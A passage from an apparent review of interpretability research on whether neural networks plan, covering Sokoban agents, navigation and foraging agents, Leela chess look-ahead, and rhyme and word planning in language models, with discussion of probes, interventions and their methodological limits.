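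The network's output stage works only with 10×10 boards. For larger boards, the experimenters replaced it with an action probe of 135 parameters, which matched the original output stage's choice of action 77.9% of the time. The experiment therefore tests the mechanism that builds the plan, but not the complete agent. Other changes, such as multiplying all the network's weights, worked less well, so the gain seems to depend on the kernels that the explanation identifies.

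### What the account leaves out

The kernel weights show which neighbouring activations caused a square to have a label such as DOWN. Even a more accurate probe could not show this, because it only decodes the label. The explanation applies to every board, since the weights don't change between levels.

But this explanation is partial. Twenty-one channels have no label, and some of them seem to matter on harder levels. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no reason that Taufeeque and colleagues can identify. The extension kernels alone also don't explain why routes tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of spreading in every possible direction.

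The clear patterns for straight extension and turns appeared when the researchers averaged many kernels. When they plotted the individual kernels that connect DOWN channels with each other, most did not match the ideal pattern. The average may capture what the kernels do together, but the remaining weights could have effects that nobody has described.

All the ablations, intervention scores and case studies above concern a single network. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues were fairly confident, though they could not prove it, that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban would learn the same algorithm, because separately trained networks perform similarly and also benefit from extra time. But similar behaviour is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, for the same reasons that it is weak evidence for planning.

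The group also tried several automatic methods, including sparse autoencoders, but found they didn't work well on this network. Inspecting channels by hand worked partly because so many of them already had a recognisable meaning. Labelling channels this way would be harder in the many networks that spread each concept over a large number of activations.

### Do the kernels amount to a world model?

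The extension kernels, like a world model, contain predictions about how the environment will change. A kernel that carries RIGHT from one square to the next encodes that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values encode that a box can't enter a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model, a model of what each action leads to.

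The Sokoban network has only part of a transition model. It treats each box separately and has no single representation of a future board, so it has no obvious way to work out where all the boxes would be halfway through a plan. MuZero's learned model, by contrast, can take a whole position and a chosen action and predict what follows. *Interpreting learned search* also counts the network's deletion of completed moves from its plan as part of the transition model. This is weaker evidence, because the network deletes a move only after receiving the new board, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

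Some theoretical work suggests that capable agents must have world models, even if nobody designed them in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many different goals. Each agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state, then that one", and chooses its actions accordingly. For every goal with up to n stages, its probability of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

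The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. One example is a robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If it chooses to fetch the engineer, its choice contains information about how likely the repair is to succeed. By offering many such choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

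For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.5 if the agent can handle goals with 5 stages, and at most 0.14 if it can handle 51. An agent that handles longer goals well must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment. The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals depend only on the outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

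The experimenters also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem did not cover these agents because they failed completely at some goals, but the experimenters could still recover a fairly accurate model as long as the agents did well on average.

The theorem does not show that the Sokoban agent has a world model, because the game breaks the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other. A box pushed into a corner can never come out. The agent also has only one kind of goal, getting all the boxes onto targets. The targets are in different places on each board, but the agent can't be told to visit one square and then another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with limited visibility and randomness, but those are not what keep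 the theorem from applying to Sokoban.

Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the agent's policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues show where some of the predictions are in one network and how they help to build a plan, but their evidence doesn't show that other successful agents must contain anything similar.

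Richens and colleagues also object to using interventions to prove that a world model exists. Such an experiment changes the agent's representation and checks whether the agent responds as it should if the world had changed. They argue that expecting a competent response comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. The objection is weaker against the evidence from the kernels, since the relation between a push and the box's next position appears in the weights themselves, but it does apply to conclusions that rest only on a successful intervention.

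As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, which requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If Sokoban's rules changed so that every push moved a box two squares, the extension kernels would probably predict the wrong positions, because they describe a push of one square and stay fixed after training. The network has learned enough about pushes to connect boxes to targets on unfamiliar boards, but nobody has shown that it could plan under different rules.

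## Does the method work on other agents and environments?

The two networks described so far have the same architecture and play the same game, so the findings might depend on either. Bush and colleagues believe that researchers could apply their three steps to any model-free agent in any environment. They illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that plays Breakout, the brick-breaking game mentioned earlier:

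1. Train probes to predict which bricks the agent will remove over the next ten hits of the ball.
2. Decode these predictions over time and look for a planned hole that grows through the wall from bottom to top.
3. Add the probes' vectors to the activations for bricks in another part of the wall and see whether the agent drills its hole there.

### What the recipe assumes

In the Sokoban experiments, Bush and colleagues assumed that the agent stores information about each square at the matching position in its network. They think this may also hold for convolutional networks that play Atari games. The assumption probably fails for networks without a spatial layout, such as a fully connected network that controls a simulated robot.

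Probes for such a network need a whole layer as input, which makes them much larger. In Sokoban, one 1×1 probe with 160 weights serves all 64 squares. A probe that receives all 2,048 activations of a layer needs 10,240 weights to predict five classes for one square, so 64 such probes need 655,360. These larger probes would require more training data, and a high score would be weaker evidence about the agent because the probes could compute more of the answer themselves. Interventions would also be less precise, since changing the plan for one square would require changing activations throughout the layer.

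The experiments also assumed that the agent represents concepts linearly. Concepts represented non-linearly would require a non-linear probe, which might compute the answer itself. Such a probe also has no single concept vector for the experimenter to add, so interventions would have to adjust the agent's activations gradually, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network.

Some of the earlier findings should apply to other agents more readily than others. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists criteria for emergent planning that closely follow Bush and colleagues' results. Several, such as representing consequences many steps ahead and revising routes that fail, could apply to almost any agent. Others refer to ConvLSTM cell states or to routes that grow from boxes and targets, and an agent could plan without meeting them.

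### Other networks that play Sokoban

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks per move, and a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick. Like the DRC(3,3), both make nine layer updates before each move. The DRC(1,9) uses the same weights for all nine updates, whereas each layer of the DRC(9,1) has its own weights. Because it has only one tick per move, the DRC(9,1) is closer to an ordinary recurrent network.

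After 100 million transitions of training, the DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and the DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. With five thinking steps, their solve rates on medium levels rose by 0.8 and 5.3 percentage points.

A gain of 0.8 percentage points is very weak behavioural evidence. In a sample of 1,000 levels, that would be a net gain of eight solved levels. If the extra time helped on 30 levels and hurt on 22, for example, the difference could easily be due to chance.

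The evidence from inside the DRC(1,9) is much stronger. Probes on its cell state predict both Sokoban concepts far better than probes on the raw board. The decoded plan also becomes more accurate over the 45 ticks of five thinking steps, though this can happen without the agent solving more levels. Agent-Shortcut interventions are very successful, and Box-Shortcut interventions are less successful but still clearly beat random vectors.

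The DRC(9,1) represents Box Push Direction robustly only in layers 6 to 8, and Agent Approach Direction only in layers 8 and 9. Its decoded plan also improves during thinking steps, but the agent takes more moves to arrive at a plan than the other two DRC agents do.

Bush and colleagues had to multiply the concept vectors by 4 to steer the DRC(9,1), which may have pushed the activations outside their normal range. The factor alone doesn't show whether this happened, because the scaled vectors could still be small compared with the network's own activations.

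Box-Shortcut interventions worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network represents the boxes' routes at layers 6 to 8 but changes them only at layer 6. Agent-Shortcut interventions became more successful at later layers, perhaps because these layers compute the steps the agent needs to make the pushes.

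### A network without memory

A residual network, or ResNet, is less like the DRC agents. It consists of blocks that each compute a correction and add it to their input:

h_new = ReLU(h + F(h))

Here h is the block's input and F is a small network with two convolutions. Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet for 250 million transitions. It has no recurrence, so it computes each move from the current board alone. Standing still can't help it, because the same board always produces the same activations. If this network builds a plan in stages, it must do so across its layers.

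The 1×1 probes for Box Push Direction improved until about layer 10 and then got worse. Those for Agent Approach Direction improved until about layer 16. Bush and colleagues infer that the network first works out how to move the boxes and then how the agent must move to do so. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar dependence in their DRC network, which derives the agent's planned moves from the boxes' routes. The scores may fall in the last layers because those layers need to keep only the information relevant to the next move and the value estimate.

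Bush and colleagues also decoded the boxes' routes in four levels from the network's first ten layers. By layer 10, the network had a successful plan for two of the levels. In one of these, the map from layer 1 shows both left-hand boxes going to the leftmost target. In later maps, the lower box goes to a target further away, leaving the leftmost target for the upper box, which can't feasibly reach any other.

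The same change in a DRC agent would be better evidence of a revised plan. There, the same probe decodes a layer at every tick, so the map can change only if the activations do. In the ResNet, each layer has its own probe. The map from layer 1 may be only a best guess, decoded from activations that contain little information about routes. The probe for a later layer, where the activations contain more, would then produce a different map even if the network had never represented the first route.

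The interventions used vectors multiplied by 4, as in the DRC(9,1). They were very successful at the ResNet's first layer in both kinds of shortcut level, although the probes are more accurate at later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan at the first layer and then refines it, which would make the plan especially easy to change there.

More generally, a probe's accuracy depends on the computation the network has already done, while an intervention's success depends on the computation that remains. The network has 23 blocks left to build a plan consistent with a change made at layer 1, but only eight after a change at layer 16, when the activations already contain a developed route that conflicts with the change.

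The intervention at layer 1 may also have succeeded for a simpler reason. Activations near the input probably represent the board more than any plan, and every wall square has the label NEVER, so the layer-1 probe may predict NEVER partly by detecting walls. Adding its NEVER vector to the short route could make later layers process those squares as walls, and the agent would then take the long route. In that case, the intervention would have changed the plan only indirectly, by changing the network's representation of the board. An experimenter could check this by training a probe for walls at layer 2 and applying it after the intervention.

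### A different game

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, which takes place in a 13×13 maze. Ghosts chase the agent, which earns a reward of 1 for each piece of food it eats. Each maze also has four power pills, worth 2 each, which make the ghosts flee for 20 turns. While the ghosts are fleeing, the agent can eat them for 5 each. When all the food is gone, the same maze fills up again and new ghosts appear.

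The researchers first probed the Mini PacMan agent for Agent Approach Direction, the concept they had used in Sokoban, and found little evidence of it. A likely reason is that this label covers the rest of the episode. A Sokoban episode ends after at most 120 steps, but a Mini PacMan agent may clear the same maze several times. It will probably cross most squares again, in directions that depend on ghosts that haven't appeared yet.

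After some experimentation, Bush and colleagues found two concepts that probes could decode. Agent Approach 16 tracks which squares the agent will visit in the next 16 steps, and Agent Approach Direction 16 adds the direction. 1×1 probes did nearly as well as 3×3 probes on the concept without directions, but much worse on the one with directions. The researchers can't tell whether the agent represents only the squares, or also represents the directions but spreads them over neighbouring positions.

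The label's definition might contribute to this difference. In their text, Bush and colleagues define the directional concept as the direction in which the agent steps off a square, but their figure captions describe the direction in which it steps onto one. The two directions differ wherever the path turns. If the network stored one and the labels recorded the other, the correct direction would often be at a neighbouring position, where only a 3×3 probe could find it.

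The decoded paths are usually connected and develop over time, as in Sokoban. But the agent changes large parts of its plan more often and seems to consider several paths at once. It also seems to plan as far as a goal, such as a pill or an edible ghost, which may be more or fewer than 16 steps away. Bush and colleagues therefore believe their concepts only correlate with whatever the agent uses to plan, which could explain the fairly low probe scores.

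### Searching until a concept fits

The more concepts researchers try, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by luck. If 20 irrelevant concepts each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Luck is probably not the main danger in Mini PacMan, because the researchers trained the probes on 23,000 transitions and tested them on another 6,000.

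A greater danger is choosing a concept that probes could decode from almost any competent agent. With a horizon of one step, Agent Approach Direction describes only the next move, which the network has to compute anyway. An experimenter who keeps shortening the horizon toward one step may therefore eventually get a good score even if the agent doesn't plan. This is even easier in a maze, because an agent in a corridor has little choice about its next few steps.

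Testing a range of horizons, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64 steps, would show how quickly the advantage over the raw board disappears. The experimenter could then test the same concept, unchanged, on a separately trained agent to avoid fitting the choice of concept to one network.

As a further check, an experimenter could intervene at a junction in the maze by adding vectors for one branch and seeing whether the agent takes it. Bush and colleagues applied the first two steps of the method to the Mini PacMan agent but report no interventions, which are the third step. They call their results very preliminary.

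### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The agents above see the whole board at every move. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that navigate computer models of real houses without seeing anything. The agent receives the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It can turn 10 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop. Its LSTM memory contains 3,072 numbers with no spatial layout.

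The agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses it had never entered. When the researchers rebuilt its memory at each step from only the latest observation, it almost always failed. Performance improved as the memory covered more steps, up to about 1,000. This intervention on the original agent shows that the agent needs its memory, but doesn't show what the memory contains.

Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe on the agent's memory to detect whether its last action had caused a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time, and one that used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers was right 96% of the time. They also trained a non-linear decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. On average, the area shared by the decoded and true free space was 32.5% of the total area covered by either.

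For comparison, they moved an untrained copy of the network along the same paths. A decoder trained on its memory scored 12.5%. The Sokoban experiments lacked a similar control. Because both networks follow the same paths, more regular behaviour can't explain the trained network's advantage.

In another experiment, Wijmans and colleagues copied the agent's final memory into a second agent, which then had to travel between the same two points. They scored the efficiency of each successful trip as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and gave failed trips 0. The first agent averaged 62.9% and the second 85.0%. The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed space that the first had never entered. It did equally well on the return journey.

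Some of this 22-point gain did not come from the memory. For example, the second agent never had to attempt routes on which the first had failed. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower than those with the trained agent's memory. That difference is a better estimate of how much the memory contributed.

The transplant shows that a second agent can use the information in the first agent's memory. But the researchers trained the second agent with transplanted memories, so it could have learned to extract information that the first agent ignores. The second agent is like a powerful probe whose output is a route. To test whether the first agent uses its map, researchers would have to alter the map during a journey and see whether the agent turns towards a falsely marked opening.

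Finding a map in an agent's memory also doesn't show that the agent plans. Wijmans and colleagues trained non-linear decoders to predict from an agent's memory where it had been and where it would go. For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for control decoders given memories from unrelated journeys. Predictions ten steps ahead were also more accurate than the control's, but those much further ahead were not. The researchers point out that an agent would not choose a path it knew would force it to turn back, so its memory can't be expected to predict such detours.

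The study therefore applies the first step of the method to maps and collisions, with only a limited test for future movements. It doesn't trace how a plan forms or alter one. The map may also depend on the agent being blind. For an agent with a depth camera, the decoded floor plan scored 40.1%, compared with 42.9% for an untrained network, although the trained network scored higher on a different measure, 61.8% to 53.1%. An agent that can see nearby walls may have less need to remember them.

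### Foraging agents

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a 96×96 world where the agent sees only a 9×11 window and must eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Trained agents first explore in widening loops and later return directly to food patches they have visited. Across a total of 7,978 choices, five agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and avoided patches where they had met more predators.

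The researchers call this behaviour planning-like. They also trained linear decoders on the network's 512 recurrent activations. These decoders could predict the agent's position, relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The chance baseline was the agent's average displacement.

Predicting a future position doesn't necessarily require a plan, especially as these agents periodically return to where they started. Suppose the agent's position along one axis varies around the start with variance σ², and its positions now and 50 steps later have a correlation of 0.5. Guessing that it will stay where it is gives a mean squared error of

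2σ²(1 − 0.5) = σ²

Guessing that it will be half as far from the start gives

σ²(1 − 0.5²) = 0.75σ²

A linear decoder can make this better guess from the current position alone. A control decoder given only the agent's current position and recent movements would show how much the network's activations add.

The network also had direct help in representing its position. Besides earning rewards, it had to output an estimate p̂ of its true position p, and training reduced the additional loss

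L = average of ‖p̂ − p‖²

Without this loss, decoding fell to chance, so reward alone was not enough to give these agents a position code that a linear decoder could read. Removing the loss reduced performance in large arenas but had little effect on the agents' patterns of movement. Much of their planning-like behaviour may therefore not depend on the representation the decoders found, though this comparison involves separately trained agents.

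Simmons-Edler and colleagues did part of the first step by decoding future positions. They tracked decoding accuracy over the course of training, but not how a predicted route changes before a decision, and they report no interventions on activations. The choice between food patches would suit an intervention experiment. If a decoder could predict which patch the agent was about to visit, the experimenter could change the activations to favour another patch and see whether the agent went there instead.

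## What have the same tests found in chess networks and language models?

Researchers can also look for planning in networks that play chess, a much more complicated game than Sokoban. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine built like AlphaZero, with a neural network and a separate search program. Researchers can leave out the search program and play the move to which the network gives the highest probability. Any look-ahead must then happen inside the network, in a single pass from position to move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot using only such a network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

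Leela's network learned to imitate a planner that has the exact rules of chess, whereas the Sokoban agents learned only from rewards. In Leela's training games, the search program chose the moves, and training adjusted the network's move probabilities to match the results of the search. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games that an earlier network had played with search. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore weak evidence that planning arises without a planner in training. But the training did not specify how to reproduce a search's answer in 15 layers, and the network could have relied on a large stock of heuristics instead of looking ahead.

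### The 2024 study of Leela

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the third move in a line is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
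- Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Such positions are hard to play by simple rules, and their continuation is predictable enough to look for in the activations. They are also unusual, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

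The first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, a program made a few hundred slightly altered positions, for instance by adding or removing a pawn. It looked for an alteration that made the winning move much worse by Leela's evaluation but hardly changed the smaller network's output. A difference that only the stronger network detects is more likely to involve look-ahead. The researchers then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

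They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. In the example, Leela's choice of the knight move to g6 thus depends on activations at h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

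This result alone could have a simpler explanation. The activations at h4 might mark the square as a weak point in Black's position, without representing any future rook move. To find out how the network uses the information, Jenner and colleagues examined its attention heads. Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models, and processes the 64 squares as a language model processes words. In each layer, 24 attention heads carry information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes in from every other.

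Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting only the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after the third move. In puzzles whose lines continued beyond that move, they blocked the information flowing out of the square where it ends, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a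 random square, had little effect. The effect therefore depends on which piece will arrive, which is hard to reconcile with the network only marking the square as weak.

The last test was a probe for the third move. It gives every square y a score,

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y is the activations at y, h_t is the activations at the square where the first move lands, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. On puzzles outside its training set, the probe picked the right landing square for the third move 92% of the time after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights, it managed 15%. U and V contain about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 in a 1×1 Sokoban probe, so the random network is an important control.

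### One line of play or several?

Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela looks ahead along a single line of moves. They left open whether it compares different lines, which they call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined both how far ahead the network looks and how many lines it considers.

He found that patching the square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. The evidence is weak for the seventh move, the player's fourth. Patching its square had only a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better than one on a random network. Leela may look seven moves ahead in some positions, but these results do not suggest that it does so reliably.

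The same attention head also matters for later moves. It responds strongly when the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, as in a capture, and the player then moves somewhere else. It does this whether the three moves are the first to third in the line or the third to fifth. A network that had memorised separate tricks for different depths would not need a head that works at both. However, some types of line did not fit the pattern, and the head mattered more in lines that end in checkmate. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

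To study alternatives, he selected positions with two plausible and predictable lines, A and B. Leela had to give each line's first move a probability of at least 30% and the moves that followed at least 70%. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met these and his other conditions. Patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. Leela therefore seems to represent the continuations of both moves, and both affect its choice.

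This does not show that Leela compares the two outcomes. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose moves A and B both have a score of 2 and the other moves have negligible probability. A and B then each have a probability of 50%. If patching lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73%, even though A's score is unchanged. Two separate look-ahead processes, each raising the score of its own first move, would therefore produce the results that Cruz found. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed similarly chooses the box route with the stronger activation.

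A better test would change what one line achieves while keeping its moves the same. For example, the third move of line B could capture a queen in one position and a pawn in another. If Leela compares outcomes, it should be more likely to choose line B when that move captures the queen, even when a weaker network doesn't detect the difference.

### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

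Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a technique called the logit lens to follow Leela's preferred move from layer to layer. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the network's normal output stage. This gives a complete set of move probabilities for every layer without training a probe.

They let these shortened networks play each other and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%:

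| Last layer used | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (complete network) | 2,268 |

Most of the improvement comes in the early and late layers, with little in between. The type of move preferred also changes. In one puzzle that requires a knight sacrifice, the preferred moves are captures in the early layers, a check at layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The sacrifice appears only in the final output. As with the ResNet that plays Sokoban, these changes are not necessarily revisions of a plan.

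In some puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the complete network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using selection rules like those of the 2024 study, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the complete network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead.

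With so many layers, some forgotten puzzles will be cases where one layer guessed the right move by luck. But 63.4% were still solved after the attention step of the last layer, so the network usually lost the right move in its last computation. The tests from 2024 gave similar results on these puzzles. Patching the square of the third move had a large effect, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Look-ahead was still present and raised the probability of the winning move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

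Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. They used the formulas in Stockfish 8 to score features of the position, such as king safety, and measured how strongly each layer's probabilities favoured moves that improve each feature. The late layers put more weight on safety and less on attack. They then added a vector at layer 13 that reduces the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

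Random vectors did much worse, so the direction matters. But the added vector was half as long as a typical activation vector at that layer, which may have taken the network outside its normal range. On another set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Part of the gain may therefore come from a general tendency to play aggressive moves, which tend to work in puzzles, rather than from recovering solutions the network had already found.

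These puzzles also provide evidence on whether Leela compares lines. The network's value head estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues gave it the positions after the winning move and after Leela's chosen move, and it rated the first higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. If Leela had compared the consequences of its candidate moves this accurately, it would have played the winning one, so it must have chosen its move some other way, at least in these positions.

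The training target doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles either. When the researchers ran the search used in training on these puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its exploration to the winning move, so the network would have been trained to play that move if such positions had come up. A preference for safety presumably works well in most games, and the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong. A network that usually meets the third condition of Bush and colleagues' definition can still fail it on a particular move.

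### What is a plan in a text?

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It can't go back, so a word it will need later may depend on the words it writes now. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this to define planning that a model does without writing the plan down. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or idea that meets two conditions:

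1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word or idea later on, beyond the very next token.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

When completing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and erasing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the model doesn't need to prepare for "Austin".

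The second condition excludes many cases where a model merely encodes what is coming. But the definition is less demanding than Bush and colleagues' in one respect, because it doesn't require the model to evaluate a plan by predicting where it leads. A model that always chose the first candidate word and fitted the sentence to it would meet the definition.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

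In a similar task about animals leaving a group, the smaller models could work out that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog". They found the right noun but did not use it to choose the earlier verb, so an inability to find the noun doesn't explain their failures.

The researchers used transcoders, which resemble the sparse autoencoders described earlier but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. They found features for planned words such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Multiplying random features did not help.

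The "accountant" feature might still push the output towards "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To test this, the researchers froze the model's other features so that only this direct effect remained. The intervention then had a much smaller effect, so most of its original effect passes through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning, but the plan reaches only one word past the article.

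### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets allow a longer test, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied them in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It had a feature for "rabbit" that controlled the final word and helped shape the words before it. When Lindsey and colleagues altered such representations, both the final word and the words before it changed.

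This would satisfy both conditions over most of a line of verse. But Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the same model. Hanna and Ameisen ran a comparable experiment on the Qwen-3 models. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below its rate of about 60% for rhyming correctly without the intervention.

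The words in the middle of the line changed too. To test whether this was backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the altered words had done little to make that rhyme more likely. These models mostly use information about the rhyme near the end of the second line, when attention heads retrieve it from the end of the first.

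Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where the model stores this information as it writes. They compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it. A model that prepares its rhyme before starting the second line might store it at the line break. They studied models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.

Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break, and in the largest models of all three families they did clearly better there than at later positions. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The effect was close to zero in every other model, including Llama-3.1 70B, which is more than twice as large. Those models kept attending to the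 first line's rhyming word instead. The probes alone would have suggested that all the large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

The estimate for Gemma is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. In that model, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyming word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads carry most of it. Changing only what these heads carried from the word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of cases.

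Even Gemma's result is not clear evidence of a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The test checks whether the new line ends in the other rhyme, so the line break could encode only a sound, such as "-ight", rather than a particular word. The test also doesn't show whether the model generated the middle of the line to fit the ending. The most complete evidence for a planned rhyme still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

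### Predicting the animal in a story

In one of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, a probe and an intervention led to opposite conclusions. The experiment was based on work by Dong and colleagues (2025), who trained probes to predict features of a model's future answer and treated the probes' success as evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked it to continue each story with one sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the cases where the new animal was one of that model's four most common. They then used a small non-linear probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

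For Llama-3 8B, the macro F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Two of the Qwen-3 models scored close to 0.6, and the rest stayed below 0.5. With four animals, a probe that always gave the same answer would score less than 0.25. So in some models, the activations contained a good deal of information about which animal would appear several words later.

The researchers then tested whether this information determined which animal the model wrote. They paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second, at every layer at once. Whatever the probe had used at that position now came from the other story. If this information had been a plan, the model should have written the other story's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model tested, and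 in most cases the animal didn't change.

The first sentence of the story probably explains both results. A sentence about a forest makes a fox more likely than a fish, and a probe can learn such associations. The model can also attend to that sentence when it has to name an animal. Replacing the activations at the last token does not prevent this, because the earlier tokens are unchanged.

That limits what the failed intervention can rule out. Changing the last token of the prompt might not remove a plan spread over several tokens, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they might have needed to change several features together. They still think planning is unlikely here, partly because in one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox" would suit many other animals. The model had nothing to prepare, so it could choose the animal when it reached that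 word. A Sokoban agent usually can't wait to decide, because an early push may make the level unsolvable.

### Does the training encourage planning?

Language models first learn to predict the next token in existing text. At this stage they are not reinforcement learning agents, since they take no actions and receive no reward. Their mistakes also don't affect the text they are given next. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", training corrects the prediction, but the model then has to predict the next word, "accountant", from the real "an" rather than from its own "a".

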